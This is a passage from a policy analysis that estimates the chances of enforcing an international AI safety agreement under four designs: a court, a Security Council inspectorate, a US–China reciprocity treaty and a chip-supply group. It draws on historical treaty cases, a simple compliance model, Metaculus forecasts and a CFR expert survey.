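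That may overstate the UN Security Council's effectiveness, because its attention does not last. Fifteen years after it referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, nine publicly known suspects in the case were still free, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action. The Council could not penalize a permanent member for violating an AI safety agreement, since that member could veto the penalty.

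**A US–China agreement enforced by reciprocity** would bind both governments by definition. Washington confronted Moscow over three of the four breaches, or arguable breaches, of their two-party treaties described earlier, but not over the first inland radars. That gives a range of 30 to 95 per cent for opening a case. Washington acted in all three cases, which gives 45 to 100 per cent for carrying out the measure. The treaty survived only once, after Krasnoyarsk, so the range for the last step is 5 to 80 per cent.

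The midpoint estimates give a 23 per cent chance that the other side finds the breach and responds, but only a 10 per cent chance that it does both and the agreement survives. Under reciprocity, punishing a cheat often means ending the deal. Reciprocity also does nothing directly about countries outside the agreement, although Finke expects the signatories to press them to sign because they would see the danger as a threat to everyone.

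A group that controls the supply of chips is certain to clear the first step, even with a country that has joined no agreement, because it can deny that country chips. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The group is as likely to open a case as the court is, and its measures are as likely to be carried out as sanctions are. Surviving retaliation is as hard for the group as it is for the court.

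This row of the table assumes that the great power violating the agreement is China. If the violator were the United States, the estimate would be close to zero, because the main chip suppliers depend on US protection. Even for China the estimate may be too high, since denying it chips would not affect those it makes itself or has already installed.

| Design | Violator | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
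| Court with universal aims and no police | Small state | 0.5% | 8% | 36% |
| | Great power | Near 0 | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| Inspectorate reporting to the Security Council | Small state | 0.4% | 10% | 50% |
| | Permanent member | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-party agreement with reciprocity | Small state | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| | United States or China | 0.2% | 10% | 57% |
| Group controlling chip supply | Small state | 3% | 22% | 68% |
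| | China | Under 0.1% | 5% | 37% |

The ranges overlap almost everywhere, so small differences between the middle figures mean nothing. Two differences are large enough to take seriously. A chip group looks better against small states than either a court or the Council, mainly because nobody has to join or be arrested. A two-party agreement is roughly a hundred times more likely than a court to punish a great power and survive.

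The draft by Scher and colleagues would combine a coalition led by the United States and China with control of chips. If we use the middle figures and assume the two penalties are independent once someone has found the breach, combining them raises the chance of enforcement against China only from 10 to 14 per cent. Neither penalty can be applied unless someone finds the breach.

### Would the method have worked before?

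The Yugoslav tribunal tests the court design. The Security Council's resolution bound Serbia and Croatia, and the tribunal had already charged its 161 suspects, so only the last two steps were uncertain. At the ICC's arrest rates, between 6 and 50 per cent of the suspects would have faced the tribunal, with a middle figure of 27 per cent, but nobody who was alive and still wanted escaped.

That is a clear failure. The tribunal had outside pressure behind it that the ICC has rarely had, which explains most of the failure. If every measure against a small state were eventually carried out, the high figure for the court design would rise from 36 to 71 per cent. So a small state that badly wants something from the enforcers belongs near the top of its range or above it.

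But the tribunal had 18 years to get its suspects into custody. Of the five suspects whose cases were described earlier (Milošević, Gotovina, Karadžić, Mladić and Hadžić), only Milošević was in custody within two years of the charges becoming public. That rate, one in five, is within the range the method gave. An AI agreement would usually need an answer within months, so the ICC's figures may be less misleading than the tribunal's final record. The method also gives almost no chance of a case against a great power succeeding, which is consistent with the prosecutor never opening one over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

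The INF Treaty is harder to use as a fair test, because it is one of the few cases behind the two-party figures. In the three remaining cases, Washington confronted Moscow twice and acted both times, and the treaty survived once. The ranges based on those counts imply that, after finding the Russian missile, the United States had a 39 per cent chance of responding with a penalty and a 19 per cent chance of doing so without losing the treaty. Washington did respond, by withdrawing, and the treaty ended.

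The method correctly rated the treaty unlikely to survive a penalty, but it also rated a penalty less likely than not, and there was one. It did not indicate that the penalty would take five years. In both tests it predicted less punishment than happened, partly because taking the midpoint of a wide range pulls a high rate towards half. For example, two successes out of two become 67 per cent. The middle figures in the table are probably somewhat low for the same reason, but two tests, both on famous cases, are not enough to support a correction.

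### Why states might comply anyway

Under the compliance condition, a government complies if p × (S + R) exceeds G, where p is the chance of being caught, S is the loss from sanctions, R is the loss from the other side's response, and G is the gain from cheating. A 10 per cent chance that a breach is successfully punished therefore does not mean that 90 per cent of governments will cheat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great power would gain 100 from a secret training run and that others would find out half the time. If they did, a court would have a 1% chance of imposing a penalty of 200, so the expected penalty, S, is 2. The rival would have a 90% chance of restarting its own programme, causing the cheat a loss of 250, so the expected loss from the rival's response, R, is 225. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 0.5 × (2 + 225), or about 114. This exceeds the gain, so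 the government complies, even though the court would punish only one breach in 200. Without the rival's response, the expected loss falls to 1 and the government cheats.

Of four treaties between Washington and Moscow that set real limits (ABM, INF, START I and New START), three apparently went a decade without a serious breach. The exception is the ABM Treaty, because the Soviet Union must have started building the Krasnoyarsk radar some time before American satellites found it in 1983. That record suggests a 30 to 95 per cent chance that a two-party agreement will be kept for ten years, far above the 10 per cent chance that a breach of one would be punished.

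An AI agreement would probably do worse than the missile treaties. Missiles took years to build, and the balance between two large arsenals changed slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* models governments as losing their reason to comply after about 19 months. Lasting two or three years would be a more reasonable test for a pause in frontier development, and the lower half of the range would be a more reasonable guess.

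Reputation could add to S, but its value depends on whether countries with advanced AI keep trading with countries without it, which Finke calls uncertain. A government that expected AI to make it independent of its trading partners would care less about its reputation with them.

The overall compliance rate would be as uninformative for an AI safety treaty as it is for the Rome Statute, because most countries have no company able to break a strict limit. If 193 countries joined and five of the ten capable of building a forbidden system built one, compliance would be 97 per cent, but the treaty would have failed.

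### What forecasters expect

The published forecasts concern whether an AI treaty will exist. The Metaculus question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about when the United States and China will both have signed one, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), also on Metaculus, is about when both will be parties to one.

| Event | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
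|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have signed | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both have signed | August 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |

By August 2025, the forecast chance of both countries being parties had fallen to 16 per cent by 2030 and 25 per cent by 2035, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. Comparing these figures with that month's forecasts for signing suggests that a signed treaty had only about a 60 per cent chance of binding both countries by the same date. That seems sensible, given that Clinton signed the Rome Statute but never sent it to the Senate.

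These forecasts are more than a year old and predate the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and both leaders' talk of guardrails in November. The odds of some treaty may have risen since, but the questions cover any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, and an agreement to exchange reports might count. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35 per cent chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international AI safety organisation before 2029, though such an organisation might have no power over anyone.

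The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. It asked how coherent AI governance would be by 2035, on a scale where 100 meant that all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that the median answer was 29 and that more than 80 per cent of respondents answered below 50. These scores are not probabilities. Most respondents were in North America and most were not AI specialists, so the survey mainly reflects opinion in American foreign policy circles.

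CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, also asked how likely it was that a binding multilateral treaty on frontier AI, with verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting", would be in force by 2035. Brandt and Segal's account of the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, focuses on what would bring about such a treaty. The most common answer was a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, which Brandt and Segal call "a dim prospect". More than 70 per cent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent.

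None of these forecasts covers whether governments would comply with a treaty. The forecasts give a 25 per cent chance that both countries will be parties to one by 2035, and a 10 per cent chance that a two-party agreement punishes a breach and survives. The chance of both is about 2 per cent. That figure counts against claims that an enforceable treaty is nearly ready, but it is a poor guide to whether to negotiate, because most of a treaty's benefit would come from preventing breaches.

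### Which inputs move the answer most

Who violates the agreement matters more than any single step. Under the court design, the middle estimate is about 100 times lower for a great power than for a small state. Replacing the court with a two-party agreement restores most of that loss.

For each design, the next table varies each step in turn from the low end to the high end of its range, while keeping the other steps at their midpoints.

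| Step changed | Court, small state (8%) | Two-party agreement (10%) | Chip group, China (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 6–10% | Fixed | Fixed |
| Detected | 4–12% | 5–14% | 2–7% |
| Case opened | 6–11% | 5–15% | 1–9% |
| Carried out | 2–14% | 6–13% | 2–8% |
| Survives | 8–9% | 1–18% | 1–9% |

When an international court faces a small state, its main difficulty is getting someone to arrest the suspect, and conditions on aid or trade can change that. An agreement between rivals may instead collapse when one side penalizes the other. This is a reason to use penalties smaller than withdrawal, such as delaying something else the violator wants, as Washington did over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The estimate of how often agreements survive a penalty rests on three cases, so it is among the least reliable inputs.

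Detection is the only step every design shares, and it matters for deterrence as well as punishment, although it is not the dominant factor in any row. In the compliance example above, the great power cheats once the chance of detection falls below 44 per cent, which is well inside the range of 25 to 75 per cent.

The largest uncertainty is how much a government would gain by cheating. If a temporary lead in AI brought little lasting advantage, and G were 30 instead of 100, the government in that example would comply even if others had only a 14 per cent chance of catching it. If a short lead could be decisive, and G were 1,000, it would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because the most it could lose is 227. No court, inspectorate or chip embargo in the table would deter it, and only stopping the training run before it finished would help.
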